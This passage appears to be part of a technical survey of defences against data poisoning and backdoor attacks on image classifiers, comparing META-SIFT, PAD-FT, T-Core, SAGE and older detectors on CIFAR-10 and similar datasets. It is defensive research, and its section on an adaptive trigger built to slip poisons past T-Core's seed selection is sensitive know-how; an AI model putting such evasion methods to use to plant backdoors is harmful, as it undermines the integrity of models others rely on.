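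CIFAR-10 images are hard for people to inspect because they are only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues leave open how well people would do at higher resolution. The five image-only attacks were all clean-label backdoors, so the study did not measure whether annotators can spot the feature-collision images used in triggerless attacks. Careful inspection does clearly work well for finding plain wrong labels.

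### Five automatic scores

An outlier filter gives every image a suspicion score and removes the highest. To build a reference set, one can use the other end of the ranking and keep the images with the lowest scores. Zeng and colleagues tried this with five scores that need no clean data:

- **Distance from the class average** compares each image's raw pixels with the average of its class.
- **Distance from a reconstructed class image** uses a model trained on the whole dataset to generate a typical image of each class, and compares each image with that.
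- **Spectral filtering** finds the main direction in which the images' features vary and measures how far each image lies along it.
- **Early loss** trains a model for five passes over the data and treats images with a low loss as suspicious, because models usually learn backdoors quickly.
- **Self-influence** estimates how much each training image affects the model's loss.

They used each score to select 100 images per class from a poisoned CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of clean images among the 100 selected from the attacker's target class. Bold marks results worse than random selection. Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor attack in which the attacker optimises the trigger to push a network strongly towards predicting the target class.

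| Selection method | Cats labelled as dogs | Narcissus | Feature collision | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.3 | 90 | 90 | 66.7 |
| Distance from class average | 92 | 90 | 90 | **63** |
| Distance from reconstructed image | 93.3 | **0** | **72.7** | **62** |
| Spectral filtering | **82.7** | 94 | **87** | 76 |
| Early loss | **69** | **82** | 92.4 | 67 |
| Self-influence | **72** | **88.3** | 91.7 | 70.3 |

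Every score did worse than random selection against at least one attack. The zero means that all 100 images the method selected as clean were poisons. A likely explanation is that the reconstructed image shows whatever the model associates most strongly with the class, which after a Narcissus attack is the trigger.

A rule for selecting clean images can work for one kind of contamination and fail for another. Choosing images with high early loss tends to avoid those with a simple trigger, which a model learns quickly, but it favours mislabelled images, which take longer to fit. When the researchers gave 20% of the dataset random wrong labels, about 90% of the images this method selected were mislabelled. A user who doesn't know how the data is contaminated can't tell which rule to trust.

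### Why finding a few clean images is the easier problem

A filter that removes poisons must either keep or remove every image. Keeping a doubtful one may let the attack survive, and removing it may waste good data. A reference set needs only some of the clean images, so someone building one can leave out all the doubtful ones. In a dataset with 588 clean images and 12 contaminated ones, a selection of 60 can omit 528 clean images and still contain no contaminated ones.

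The selection therefore needs a precision close to 100%, meaning that nearly all the selected images are clean, and recall no longer matters. The score can mix up clean and poisoned images through most of the ranking as long as one end contains only clean images. Zhang and colleagues add that poisons can take many forms, while clean images are more stable and uniform, which makes at least some clean images easier to identify.

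The five scores show that even this easier problem is hard. The best result against Narcissus left six poisoned images among 100 from the target class.

### The idea behind META-SIFT

A model trained only on clean data should make large errors on contaminated data. Suppose an attacker pastes a trigger onto a frog photograph and labels it "ship". A model that has never learned the trigger will probably predict "frog", so its loss, the penalty for disagreeing with the given label, will be high. META-SIFT looks for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other.

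Let D be the dataset and B the part used for training. Let L(θ, z) be the loss on a labelled image z of a model with parameters θ. The method tries to solve two problems, one inside the other:

B* = argmax over B of Σ L(θ*(B), z), summed over every z in D but outside B,

where θ*(B) = argmin over θ of Σ L(θ, z), summed over every z in B.

The inner problem is ordinary training on B. The outer problem is to choose B so that the trained model performs as badly as possible on the rest of the dataset. B must also contain the same number of images from each class and make up at least a fraction 1 − ε of the dataset, where ε is the highest fraction of poisoned images the user thinks possible.

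Without the size condition, B could end up containing the poisons instead of the clean images. Suppose a class of 100 images labelled "dog" includes ten cats. A model trained on the 90 dogs has a high loss on the ten cats, but a model trained to call those ten cats "dogs" may also have a high loss on the 90 real dogs. The total loss could be larger in the second case because it covers more images. Requiring B to contain most of the data rules out that solution, but only if poisons are a minority, so META-SIFT has to assume that they are.

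### Making the search practical

Solving this exactly would mean training a model for every possible B. Even with 600 images, there are about 10¹⁷⁹ ways to choose half of them. Zeng and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no choice with a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 for each image. The inner problem minimises Σ vᵢL(θ, zᵢ), so images with high weights count more in training. The outer problem maximises Σ (1 − vᵢ)L(θ*(v), zᵢ), so images with low weights count more in the test. Because these weights can change gradually, they can be optimised with the gradient methods normally used to train neural networks.

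A dataset of 50,000 images would still need 50,000 separate weights. Instead, a small network with about 100 nodes takes an image's loss and returns its weight. The search then adjusts only that network's parameters. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train a classifier for one pass over the dataset, with every image weighted equally.
2. Make a second pass in small batches. For each batch, take a trial training step, use the result to adjust the weight-assigning network, then take the real training step with the new weights. To save time, the adjustment uses only some of the classifier's last layers.
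3. Repeat the first two steps with different random seeds. Each run produces a classifier and a weight-assigning network, which together form one "Sifter". The main tests used five.
4. Make a randomly altered copy of the dataset for each Sifter by cropping, rotating, flipping and blurring the images, and let the Sifter assign weights to that copy.
5. Average each image's weights across the Sifters and select the highest-weighted images from every class.

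This practical version starts with nearly all the weights high and stops after one pass of adjustments, so most of them stay high even though it doesn't enforce the size condition directly.

Averaging over several Sifters lets META-SIFT select many more images before a poisoned one gets in. In a BadNets test on CIFAR-10, the limit was 155 images per class with one Sifter and 517 with five, but using ten added only 16 more. The random alterations had an even larger effect. Without them, the limit was 28 per class, compared with at most 15 for the other scores. Most of META-SIFT's advantage in this test therefore came from checking whether an image kept its high weight after cropping, flipping and blurring. Users may need to choose alterations that suit their images, since flipping a chest X-ray, for example, puts the heart on the wrong side.

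### How pure the selected sets were

Zeng and colleagues tested META-SIFT against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 9 to 11 on each of the other datasets: traffic signs, photographs of famous people, and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. They selected 1,000 images each time and ran every test three times. In the main tests, none of the selected sets contained poisoned images.

Those results are more impressive when more of the target class is poisoned. When only 1% is poisoned, a random selection of 100 images from the class would contain about one poisoned image, so selecting none is a small improvement. META-SIFT also selected none when 40% was poisoned, where a random selection would contain about 40.

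With 1,000 references chosen by META-SIFT, I-BAU reduced the success rate of a BadNets attack on the traffic-sign model to 10.65%, compared with 12.58% using truly clean references and 96.55% using random ones. The five Sifters took about 500 seconds on CIFAR-10, whereas three of the simpler scores first needed a full training run of about 5,400 seconds. The main drawback was memory use, because META-SIFT requires several models and altered copies of the data.

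Zeng and colleagues also tried to defeat META-SIFT by adding noise to the poisons until a model trained on clean data had almost no loss on them, which removes the signal the method is meant to use. META-SIFT still selected no poisons. But the noise also made two of the three attacks largely ineffective, cutting the success rate of Narcissus from 100% to 5.8% and that of the attack that labelled cats as dogs from 27.6% to 6.4%, so those two results are weak evidence that the method is robust. The BadNets result is stronger evidence because the backdoor still worked 89% of the time. The random alterations may have disrupted the noise, but the experiment didn't isolate their effect.

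### Where it stops working

META-SIFT's minority assumption applies to each class separately. When poisons made up half of the affected data, about 12% to 32% of the images it selected were poisons, depending on the attack. An attacker needs few poisons to reach half of a small class, as with the 25 poisons among 50 ships in the earlier experiment.

Abad and colleagues' independent tests may show the same problem. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images in each of 100 classes, average attack success with META-SIFT rose from 8.3% when 0.5% of the dataset was poisoned to 22.7% at 1% and 47.5% at 5%. One percent of the dataset is 500 images, so if an attacker relabels them all to one class, that class has as many poisoned images as clean ones. At 5%, the poisoned images outnumber the clean ones five to one.

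In the same tests, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 9–13% even with no attack, possibly because Abad and colleagues trained their models mainly on the selected images. Zeng and colleagues warn against that because the subset is too small to train a good model on its own. On the full ImageNet, META-SIFT was the only defence tested that both kept accuracy high, at roughly 66–80%, and held attack success to about 1% or less.

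META-SIFT can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset. On the traffic sign dataset, it could pick around 4,000 clean images when some labels were wrong, but only about 2,000 under the Narcissus attack. When Han and colleagues used its ranking to filter out poisoned images, they caught at most about a fifth of them, so a clean selection at the top of the ranking doesn't mean that the poisoned images are at the bottom.

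The 5% limit is serious for a small downstream dataset. It allows 30 images out of 600, fewer than any of the five defences in the first table used. The smallest dataset in the original tests, the photographs of famous people, had about 150 images per person, close to the class size in the chest CT example. But it had 12,454 images of 83 people, so each classifier had far more data to learn from. With batches of 100, two passes over 600 images take 12 training steps, compared with 1,000 for CIFAR-10. A user would probably have to make more passes or start from a pre-trained encoder, but Zhang and colleagues found META-SIFT less reliable when the encoder stays frozen.

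### PAD-FT: trusting the images that the model finds easiest

*PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) uses a much simpler way to select a clean subset. The user trains a model on the contaminated dataset as usual, measures its loss on every training image and keeps the images with the lowest loss in each class. In the main tests this gave 2,500 images, or 5% of the dataset. PAD-FT then uses these images to repair the model, first limiting unusually strong activations and then retraining only the last layer.

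META-SIFT's selection score is a symmetric cross-entropy, α·CE(p, y) + (1 − α)·CE(y, p), where CE is the usual classification loss, p is the model's predicted probabilities, y is the given label and α is 0.5. The second term swaps the prediction and the label, which can make training less sensitive to wrong labels. It does not affect selection, though, because both terms fall as the model becomes more confident in the given label, so the score ranks samples in the same order as the ordinary loss.

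The weakness is that this model has already learned from the poisons. META-SIFT tries to reduce their influence during training, but PAD-FT gives them full weight. A model that has learned a backdoor well is also confident about the triggered images, so some of them may have very low loss. The early-loss score therefore treats low loss as a warning sign, the opposite of PAD-FT's rule.

PAD-FT nevertheless stopped most of the attacks in its tests. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by BadNets, attack success fell from 93.79% to 6.62%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.82% to 85.34%. Across three attacks and two poisoning rates, accuracy fell by about 4 to 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 to 19 on CIFAR-100. The paper does not report how many of the 2,500 selected images were clean, so its selection can't be compared directly with META-SIFT's. In the BadNets test, selecting 4,000 images instead of 2,500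 raised attack success to 10.96% and lowered accuracy to 82.02%, probably because the selection included more poisoned images.

A model that was not trained on the suspect dataset can also sort the data. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP to select a clean subset, then uses that subset in repair methods that normally need a clean set about 5% the size of the training data.

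## When only the last layers are trained: why standard detectors fail and what T-Core does

Many poison detectors look for traces that poisons leave in a trained network. Their designers usually assumed that the whole network would be trained on the suspect dataset. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard detectors work poorly when the user freezes the encoder and trains only the last layers. Their alternative, T-Core (short for Trusted Core), starts with a few images that are very likely clean and gradually adds others.

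### Five standard detectors

Activation clustering (2018) examines one class at a time. It takes each image's features from the last hidden layer and uses the K-means algorithm to divide the class into two groups. In a class with a backdoor, one group may consist mostly of poisons, because the network classifies them by the trigger and the other images by their content. A group is suspect if it is much smaller than the other.

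Spectral signatures, from the same year, is the method behind the spectral filtering score in the META-SIFT experiments. Let rᵢ be the features of image i, r̄ the average over its class, and v the direction, a vector of length 1, in which the features of the class vary most. The score is

τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

or the squared distance from the average in that direction. If the poisons lie well to one side of the clean images, v points roughly from one group to the other and the poisons score highly. The filter removes the top scorers from each class, usually one and a half times as many as the number of poisons the user expects.

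The score is less useful if clean images vary more in some other direction, such as between close-ups and distant shots. SPECTRE (2021) tries to correct for this by estimating the average and spread of the clean images with statistical methods that a minority of outliers cannot distort much. It then rescales the features so that clean images should vary equally in every direction. If the class still varies unusually in some directions, poisons are a likely cause, and SPECTRE combines those directions into its score.

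Confusion training and ASSET, both from 2023, don't need poisons to form a separate group, but they do need a clean reference set. Confusion training teaches a network the suspect dataset with its given labels and, at the same time, the clean reference images with random wrong labels. It minimises

λ·ℓ(h(X), Y) + (1 − λ)·ℓ(h(X′), Y*)

where X and Y are images and labels from the suspect dataset, X′ are clean images, Y* are their random labels, and λ sets the balance. The random labels make the network forget what birds and trucks look like. They don't affect its response to the trigger, because no reference image contains one. If the network can still predict an image's given label, a trigger is the likely reason. ASSET also trains in opposite directions on the two sets, lowering the loss on one and raising it on the other. The effects on ordinary images roughly cancel out, so poisons have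 an unusual loss.

### The test with a frozen encoder

Zhang and colleagues tested all five detectors on CIFAR-10. They used a ResNet18 encoder pre-trained on the 100,000 unlabelled photographs in STL-10, froze it, and trained three final layers. The two attacks were BadNets, which adds a small patch to an image, and Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Both added altered images from other classes to the "bird" class. These poisoned images made up 20% of that class (1,250 of 6,250 images) and 2.5% of the dataset. Confusion training and ASSET each received 1,000 clean images. All figures in the table are percentages.

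| Attack | Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | None | – | – | 85.04 | 92.21 |
| BadNets | Activation clustering | 71.92 | 5.61 | 82.88 | 76.02 |
| BadNets | Spectral signatures | 49.76 | 37.19 | 78.33 | 59.24 |
| BadNets | SPECTRE | 22.16 | 37.89 | 76.54 | 74.80 |
| BadNets | Confusion training | 0 | not reported | 85.04 | 92.21 |
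| BadNets | ASSET | 32.16 | 1.23 | 84.28 | 64.68 |
| Blended | None | – | – | 84.84 | 89.12 |
| Blended | Activation clustering | 0 | 6.86 | 83.74 | 82.48 |
| Blended | Spectral signatures | 64.48 | 36.81 | 78.44 | 39.21 |
| Blended | SPECTRE | 29.44 | 37.71 | 76.40 | 68.60 |
| Blended | Confusion training | 0 | not reported | 84.84 | 89.12 |
| Blended | ASSET | 22.88 | 1.46 | 83.76 | 87.10 |

No detector stopped either attack. Activation clustering caught 899 of the 1,250 BadNets poisons, but the remaining 351 were enough for the backdoor to work 76% of the time. Against Blended, it removed about 3,300 clean images and no poisons. Confusion training evidently removed nothing, since its results are identical to those with no defence. STRIP, a check designed for deployed models, flagged poisons and clean images at almost the same rate.

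The high false positive rates of spectral signatures and SPECTRE come mainly from their removal rule. The figures match removing 1,875 images, one and a half times the number of poisons, from each of the ten classes. This would remove 18,750 images, of which at most 1,250 could be poisons. The centroid filter has the same problem.

Under this rule, removing 1,875 of the 6,250 images labelled "bird" at random would catch 30% of the poisons on average. Spectral signatures caught 50% and 64% in the two tests, so its scores contained some useful information. SPECTRE did slightly worse than random, catching 22% and 29%. It also discarded so many clean images that the poisons' share of the training data rose from 2.5% to 3.1% in the BadNets test and 2.8% in the Blended test.

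### Why the poisons blend in

When the whole network is trained on the poisoned dataset, it has to learn to classify trucks with the patch as birds. The easiest way is to develop features that respond strongly to the patch, and these features distinguish the patched images from real birds. A frozen encoder can't develop such features. The last layers can learn to respond to the trigger by combining existing features, but this doesn't make the trigger more prominent in the encoder's output.

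Zhang and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions. A clear boundary separated poisoned images from clean ones after full fine-tuning, but it blurred or disappeared when only the last layers were trained.

The backdoor still works because a classifier can learn it from a small, consistent difference between poisons and clean images, whereas spectral signatures can detect only a large one. Suppose poisons make up a share ε of a class, and the trigger shifts their average features by a distance d without changing how they spread. The shift adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in its direction, which is 0.16d² when ε = 20%. If clean images hardly vary in that direction, it becomes the direction of greatest variance only when d is more than 2.5 times the clean images' standard deviation in the direction where they vary most. With 1% of the class poisoned, d must be about ten times that standard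 deviation. If the shift is smaller, the score mostly reflects ordinary differences between pictures.

Confusion training fails because a frozen encoder keeps most of what it learned about ordinary images, however many wrong labels the last layers are trained on. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the 40% of images with the lowest loss after confusion training still included many clean ones.

Learning speed is no better at identifying poisons. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence from 2021, assumes that a network learns poisons faster than clean images, so it isolates the images whose loss falls fastest. Zhang and colleagues tried it on a traffic-sign dataset with a frozen encoder. When it isolated 5% of the dataset, or 1,960 images, it caught none of the BadNets or Blended poisons. The last layers learned BadNets poisons about as fast as clean images, and Blended poisons more slowly. In another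 test, the encoder already contained a backdoor with the same trigger, and 401 of the 1,960 isolated images were poisons.

A clean reference set doesn't solve the problem either. I-BAU repaired fully trained models well in the META-SIFT experiments, but it failed when Zhang and colleagues applied it to the last layers alone, using 30% of the clean traffic-sign images. Accuracy fell from 81.79% to 16.60%, and the BadNets attack still succeeded 21.17% of the time.

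These failures are compatible with Dey and Islam's experiment, in which wrong labels were detectable with a frozen encoder but not with a network trained on them, because the methods rely on different signals. In a frozen encoder, a truck with a small patch probably still has truck-like features, so a neighbour vote such as Deep k-NN might reject its "bird" label, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test that method. Activation clustering needs patched trucks, frogs and ships to form their own group, which is more likely after the whole network has learned to respond to the patch. Neighbour voting would be less useful against a clean-label backdoor, because the altered bird images are correctly labelled.

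A user with enough memory for one full fine-tuning run could exploit this difference by fine-tuning a throwaway copy of the model, running activation clustering or spectral signatures on it to filter the data, and then training the last layers of a fresh model on what remains. It is unclear whether a few hundred images would be enough for the copy to learn the trigger distinctly.

### How T-Core chooses its first images

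T-Core first trains the last layers on the whole suspect dataset. It then records every image's features at the encoder's output and at the outputs of the first two of these last layers. It uses two rules to choose a small seed set from each class.

The majority rule keeps an image only if it belongs to the largest cluster of its class at all three points, which excludes small groups that might be poisons. The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, groups images that lie close together and doesn't need the number of groups in advance. Like META-SIFT, the rule relies on poisons being a minority in every class.

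The consistency rule ranks the images that remain. For an image x labelled k, T-Core finds the 50 nearest neighbours at each point, then counts the images that appear in all three lists and also have the label k:

c(x) = |N₁(x) ∩ N₂(x) ∩ N₃(x) ∩ Dₖ|

Here N₁, N₂ and N₃ are the lists of neighbours and Dₖ is the set of images labelled k. The 1% of each class with the highest counts become the seeds. Training the last layers can move a patched truck towards the birds, but its neighbours at the encoder's output may still be trucks. A typical bird should have many of the same bird neighbours in all three lists.

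Abbasi and colleagues note that the results of feature-based checks can depend on which layer and distance measure the user picks. T-Core reduces this weakness by using three layers, but it still relies on one distance measure, straight-line distance.

Zhang and colleagues tested the seed selection on five datasets, with nine attacks on each and between 10% and 30% of the target class poisoned. The seeds contained no poisoned samples in 212 of the 225 settings. Errors were more common on SVHN, a set of house-number photos in which other digits often appear at the edges.

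That result is stronger evidence for large datasets than for small ones. With 20% of the target class poisoned in CIFAR-10, T-Core selected 62 images from that class. A random selection of 62 would have about a one-in-a-million chance of containing no poisoned images. In STL-10, which has 500 labelled training images per class, T-Core selected five images when 10% of the target class was poisoned. Five random images would all be clean 59% of the time, so a clean seed set in one such test is weak evidence that the rules work.

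The default settings would not suit a dataset of a few hundred images. In the chest CT example, with about 165 images per class, the default 1% is one or two images, and 50 neighbours are nearly a third of the class. Computing time would not be a problem, since T-Core took 7 seconds to choose its seeds on a reduced CIFAR-10 with 100 images per class, compared with 48 seconds for META-SIFT.

### Expanding the seed set

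The seeds are too few to train a model on, so T-Core expands them into a larger trusted set:

1. Reset the last layers and train them on the suspect dataset.
2. Apply confusion training, using the current trusted set as the clean reference images.
3. Rank the other images by loss and move the 5% with the highest loss into the trusted set.
4. Repeat until the trusted set is large enough.

Confusion training failed as a detector because both clean and poisoned images had low loss. T-Core instead builds its trusted set from high-loss images, nearly all of which are clean. Training on wrong labels makes the network worse at recognising ordinary birds and trucks, which raises the loss on many of them. Images with a trigger usually keep a lower loss, so they stay out of the trusted set.

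The paper sets the default size of the trusted set at 10% of the dataset in the method description and appendix, but at 20% in the experiments. The choice made little difference to purity. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the trusted set contained at most two poisoned samples at 10% and at most seven at 20%. On STL-10, it contained none at 10% and at most three at 20%.

Expanding the trusted set further was much riskier on STL-10, the smaller dataset. When the set reached half of CIFAR-10, it included 32 of the 1,250 BadNets poisons. At half of STL-10, it included 82 of the 125, or 66%, which is worse than choosing half the images at random. Zhang and colleagues describe contamination at this size as below 1%, but those 82 poisons were 3.3% of the 2,500 selected images.

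### Cleaning the encoder

T-Core also allows for a backdoor in the encoder. It first lowers the model's accuracy on purpose by adjusting the encoder's normalisation layers, which rescale features. It then measures how much each channel, one of the encoder's many small feature detectors, helps to restore accuracy on the trusted images. The least helpful 10% of channels may contain a backdoor, so T-Core resets them and retrains them together with the last layers.

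Cleaning only the dataset would miss a backdoor already in the encoder. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes one that stays dormant until the victim fine-tunes the encoder, which activates it even when the fine-tuning data is clean.

T-Core retrains some of the encoder's channels, which gives it an advantage in accuracy comparisons with a model whose encoder stays frozen. On CIFAR-10, for example, T-Core sometimes achieved higher accuracy than the model with no defence.

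### Growing the training pool, and when to stop

T-Core first trains the final model on the trusted set, then gradually adds more images to that set. In each of the first ten rounds, it trains the model and then adds the 2% of remaining images in each class that have the lowest loss. In each of the next ten, it adds the 2% with the lowest loss among all remaining images, regardless of class. Selecting across classes makes T-Core less likely to add poisoned images from the target class just to keep the classes balanced.

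After those 20 rounds, T-Core instead makes a temporary copy of the model, trains the copy for one pass on the images still outside the pool, and adds the 5% whose loss falls least. It repeats this until the pool contains 90% of the dataset.

A low loss suggested poisoning in seed expansion, but in the first 20 rounds it suggests that an image is clean, because this model has learned only from images that are probably clean. If it predicts an image's label without having learned the trigger, the label is probably right.

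The later test assumes that poisoned images are easier to learn than difficult clean images. This is somewhat surprising, since Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference in learning speed when only the last layers were trained. The test may work better here because part of the encoder is also being trained and most of the easy clean images are already in the pool.

With the 90% limit, T-Core kept attack success below 10% when an attacker had poisoned the dataset, the encoder, or both with the same trigger. On a Vision Transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet18, it cut BadNets success from 87.57% to 4.35%, while accuracy fell from 72.17% to 70.94%. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the whole procedure took about 18 minutes and 5.3 gigabytes of graphics memory.

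Zhang and colleagues also varied the stopping point on CIFAR-10, using the Blended attack and SIG, a clean-label backdoor that adds a faint striped pattern to images of the target class.

| Share of dataset used | Blended: accuracy | Blended: attack success | Blended: poisons included | SIG: accuracy | SIG: attack success | SIG: poisons included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77.10% | 1.56% | 0 | 76.22% | 1.63% | 0 |
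| 80% | 80.63% | 2.31% | 0 | 79.41% | 2.06% | 0 |
| 85% | 82.26% | 3.71% | 5 | 81.09% | 1.87% | 0 |
| 90% | 87.35% | 5.90% | 13 | 87.31% | 2.54% | 0 |
| 95% | 86.62% | 79.38% | 88 | 87.62% | 3.11% | 9 |
| 97% | 85.54% | 71.54% | 568 | 85.13% | 12.48% | 65 |
| No defence | 84.84% | 89.12% | 1,250 | 84.72% | 89.10% | 1,000 |

Stopping at 95% instead of 90% raised the number of Blended poisons in the pool from 13 to 88, still only about 0.2% of the training images, but attack success jumped from 5.90% to 79.38%. Clean accuracy changed by less than a point, so the user would have no warning. Stopping at 95% was safe against SIG, so the best stopping point depends on the attack, which the user can't identify.

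Stopping early is safer but reduces accuracy, which fell by about ten points when the pool contained 70% of the dataset instead of 90%. Removing the same number of images at random would probably have reduced accuracy much less, because 35,000 images would remain. T-Core leaves the most difficult images until last, and those may be the ones the model learns most from. Stopping early also shortens training.

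Adding images too quickly also makes the results worse. With the 90% limit, adding 1% per class in the first ten rounds and 2% overall in the next ten gave 88.64% accuracy and 4.48% attack success against the Blended attack. When those rates were raised to 5% and 10%, accuracy fell to 82.55% and attack success rose to 44.15%. Larger steps add more images before the model has improved enough to screen them reliably.

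A 90% limit can be safe only if poisons make up no more than a tenth of the dataset. This condition is easy to meet when there are ten equal classes and only one is partly poisoned. But in a dataset with two equal classes, such as pneumonia and normal chest X-rays, poisoning a quarter of one class contaminates 12.5% of the dataset. Some poisons would then enter the pool even with a perfect ranking.

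### The cost on 5,000 images

T-Core reduces accuracy much more on STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images. Under WaNet, a backdoor attack that warps images slightly, accuracy fell from 76.21% with no defence to 64.55% with T-Core. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to incomplete training, because T-Core stops at 4,500 images. They acknowledge that scarce data is a key limitation, since a small dataset may not contain enough trustworthy images for T-Core to start reliably.

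Another pair of their tests roughly shows how much the data steps reduce accuracy. Here the encoder contained a backdoor, but all the STL-10 images were clean. Cleaning the encoder and then training on the clean dataset gave 76.26% accuracy, close to the 76.58% with no defence. The complete T-Core procedure gave 55.23%. Selecting images and growing the pool therefore seem to have lowered accuracy by about 21 points, even though there were no poisoned images to remove. On the traffic-sign dataset, with 39,209 images, the corresponding accuracies were 90.07% and 90.86%.

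Leaving out 500 images is unlikely to explain a 21-point loss alone. T-Core also starts with only a few hundred trusted images, has to retrain the reset channels, and adds the hardest images last. A dataset of 600 images would leave far fewer to train on, so a user with no specific reason to suspect poisoning could lose more by using T-Core than by training on everything.

Training on a subset doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, select images on which the network stays uncertain. They measure uncertainty with entropy,

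H(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x)

where p(c | x) is the predicted probability that image x belongs to class c, and the sum runs over the classes. The value is high when the network is undecided. They rescale the values after each pass over the data and average them over 40 passes. Poisons tend to score low, because a network that learns the trigger quickly becomes confident about them. Between passes, extra training with less definite labels makes the network even less sure of the uncertain images, which widens the gap.

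On CIFAR-10, Zhao and Wressnegger kept about 55% of the images. A network trained from scratch on those images averaged 94.38% accuracy and 1.84% attack success across eight attacks. With no defence, accuracy averaged 94.41%. When the dataset was clean, their method didn't reduce accuracy. The method can discard this much data safely, probably because it keeps many of the difficult images that T-Core leaves until last.

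In their hardest case, about 150 poisons remained in the selected subset, but the attack succeeded 5.71% of the time. T-Core's 95% pool had 88 poisons and an attack success rate of 79.38%. The attacks and training methods differed, so the number of poisons a filter misses is not enough to predict whether the attack will work.

But the method trains the entire network and relies on poisons being easy to learn, the assumption that failed with a frozen encoder. It also doesn't keep the classes balanced, which could be a problem if some classes are rare. Its test datasets were large, so it does not solve T-Core's problem with scarce data.

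### An attacker who knows how T-Core selects images

An attacker who knows the seed rules can design a trigger that makes poisons look like ideal seeds. Zhang and colleagues tested such an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, giving the attacker the encoder, the dataset and full knowledge of the rules. The attacker runs the seed selection on clean images from the target class and averages the seeds' features at each layer. The attacker then searches for a single pattern δ that brings other images as close as possible to those averages:

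minimise over δ the average of ‖hˡ(x + δ) − h̄ˡ‖ over all images x and layers l

Here hˡ is the features at layer l, and h̄ˡ is their average over the seeds. The pattern becomes the backdoor's trigger, and its strength is the largest change it makes to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Largest pixel change | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with T-Core | Poisons among the seeds |
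|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.71% | 5.65% | 0 |
| 8 | 96.08% | 13.42% | 1 |
| 12 | 96.51% | 21.49% | 4 |
| 16 | 96.75% | 92.52% | 38 |

T-Core fails at a change of 16. If 20% of the target class was poisoned, as in the main tests, T-Core would have chosen about 62 seeds from that class, and the 38 poisoned ones would be more than half. The later steps use those seeds as examples of clean images, so they can no longer keep the poisoned images out. Protection had already weakened at a change of 12, where the attack succeeded about a fifth of the time. Clean accuracy stayed between 81% and 83% at all four strengths.

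A change of 16 is about 6% of the full range. A careful reviewer might notice it, but many published clean-label attacks allow changes of that size. The attacker's access to the encoder is a stronger assumption, but it is plausible if the user fine-tunes a popular public encoder.

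## Using 22 verified images, some of them known poisons

The filters described so far start from images that are probably clean, or from no verified images at all. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, also uses a few images confirmed to be poisons. For CIFAR-10, its default verified set has 22 images from the suspect dataset: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons.

### What two known poisons add

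Clean images show what normal data looks like, so a filter that has only clean images for reference has to treat anything unusual as a possible poison, including rare but good images. A confirmed poison shows which part of feature space the attack occupies. Poisons aimed at the same target tend to resemble each other, so a filter can look for images near the known poisons and keep other unusual images.

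The known poisons are useful mainly for helping to find the rest, because deleting only them would achieve little. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1% of a training set was manipulated, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated samples did not undo the harm.

But clean images can be more useful than this argument suggests. The SCR filter of Yang and colleagues looks for deviations that many images in a class share, so it doesn't flag an image just for being unusual. However, it uses 300 clean images on CIFAR-10 and works less well with only a few per class. Known poisons may therefore reduce the number of verified images a filter needs, although the two methods were tested against different attacks and nobody has compared them directly.

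### Why 22 images cannot train a classifier

A classifier trained on 22 labelled examples to separate poisons from clean images would almost certainly overfit. It would fit those examples perfectly without learning anything that applies to other images.

SAGE describes each image with 256 numbers. With that many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 22 points according to any labelling, barring unlucky alignments. A classifier could therefore separate two arbitrary dog pictures from the other 20 images as perfectly as it separates the two poisons, so a perfect score on the verified images would be no evidence that it had learned to recognise poisons.

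SAGE avoids this by training its feature extractor, a ResNet18 with two extra layers, on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, and fitting nothing to the verified set. Each training step draws eight images from each of the 100 classes and divides them into four groups of 200. One group serves as references with known labels, and the network must predict the labels of the other 600 images from their similarity to the references. It can do this only by giving images of the same class similar features.

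Han and colleagues chose this over an ordinary pre-trained encoder because ordinary training makes classes easy to separate with a flat boundary but doesn't guarantee that similar images end up close together. Training took about 30 minutes on one graphics card, and every test used the same extractor.

### How SAGE scores an image

SAGE measures the cosine similarity between the features of two images:

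sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) = zᵢ·zⱼ / (‖zᵢ‖‖zⱼ‖)

This is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each unverified image i, SAGE then calculates a poison probability:

ĝᵢ = Σ exp(τ·sim(zᵢ, zⱼ))gⱼ / Σ exp(τ·sim(zᵢ, zⱼ))

Both sums run over the verified images j, and gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The scale τ, which the extractor learns during training, controls how much more the most similar images count. The formula is a weighted vote, and SAGE removes an image if ĝᵢ is at least 0.5, which means the known poisons carry at least half of the total weight.

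Suppose there are only three verified images. The table gives each image's similarity to a suspect image and its weight relative to image C, for two values of τ.

| Verified image | Status | Similarity | Weight, τ = 13 | Weight, τ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Poison | 0.8 | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| B | Clean | 0.7 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| C | Clean | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With τ = 13, the poison probability is 13.5 / 18.1, or 0.74, so SAGE removes the image. With τ = 3.5, the probability is 2.0 / 4.4, or 0.45, so SAGE keeps the image.

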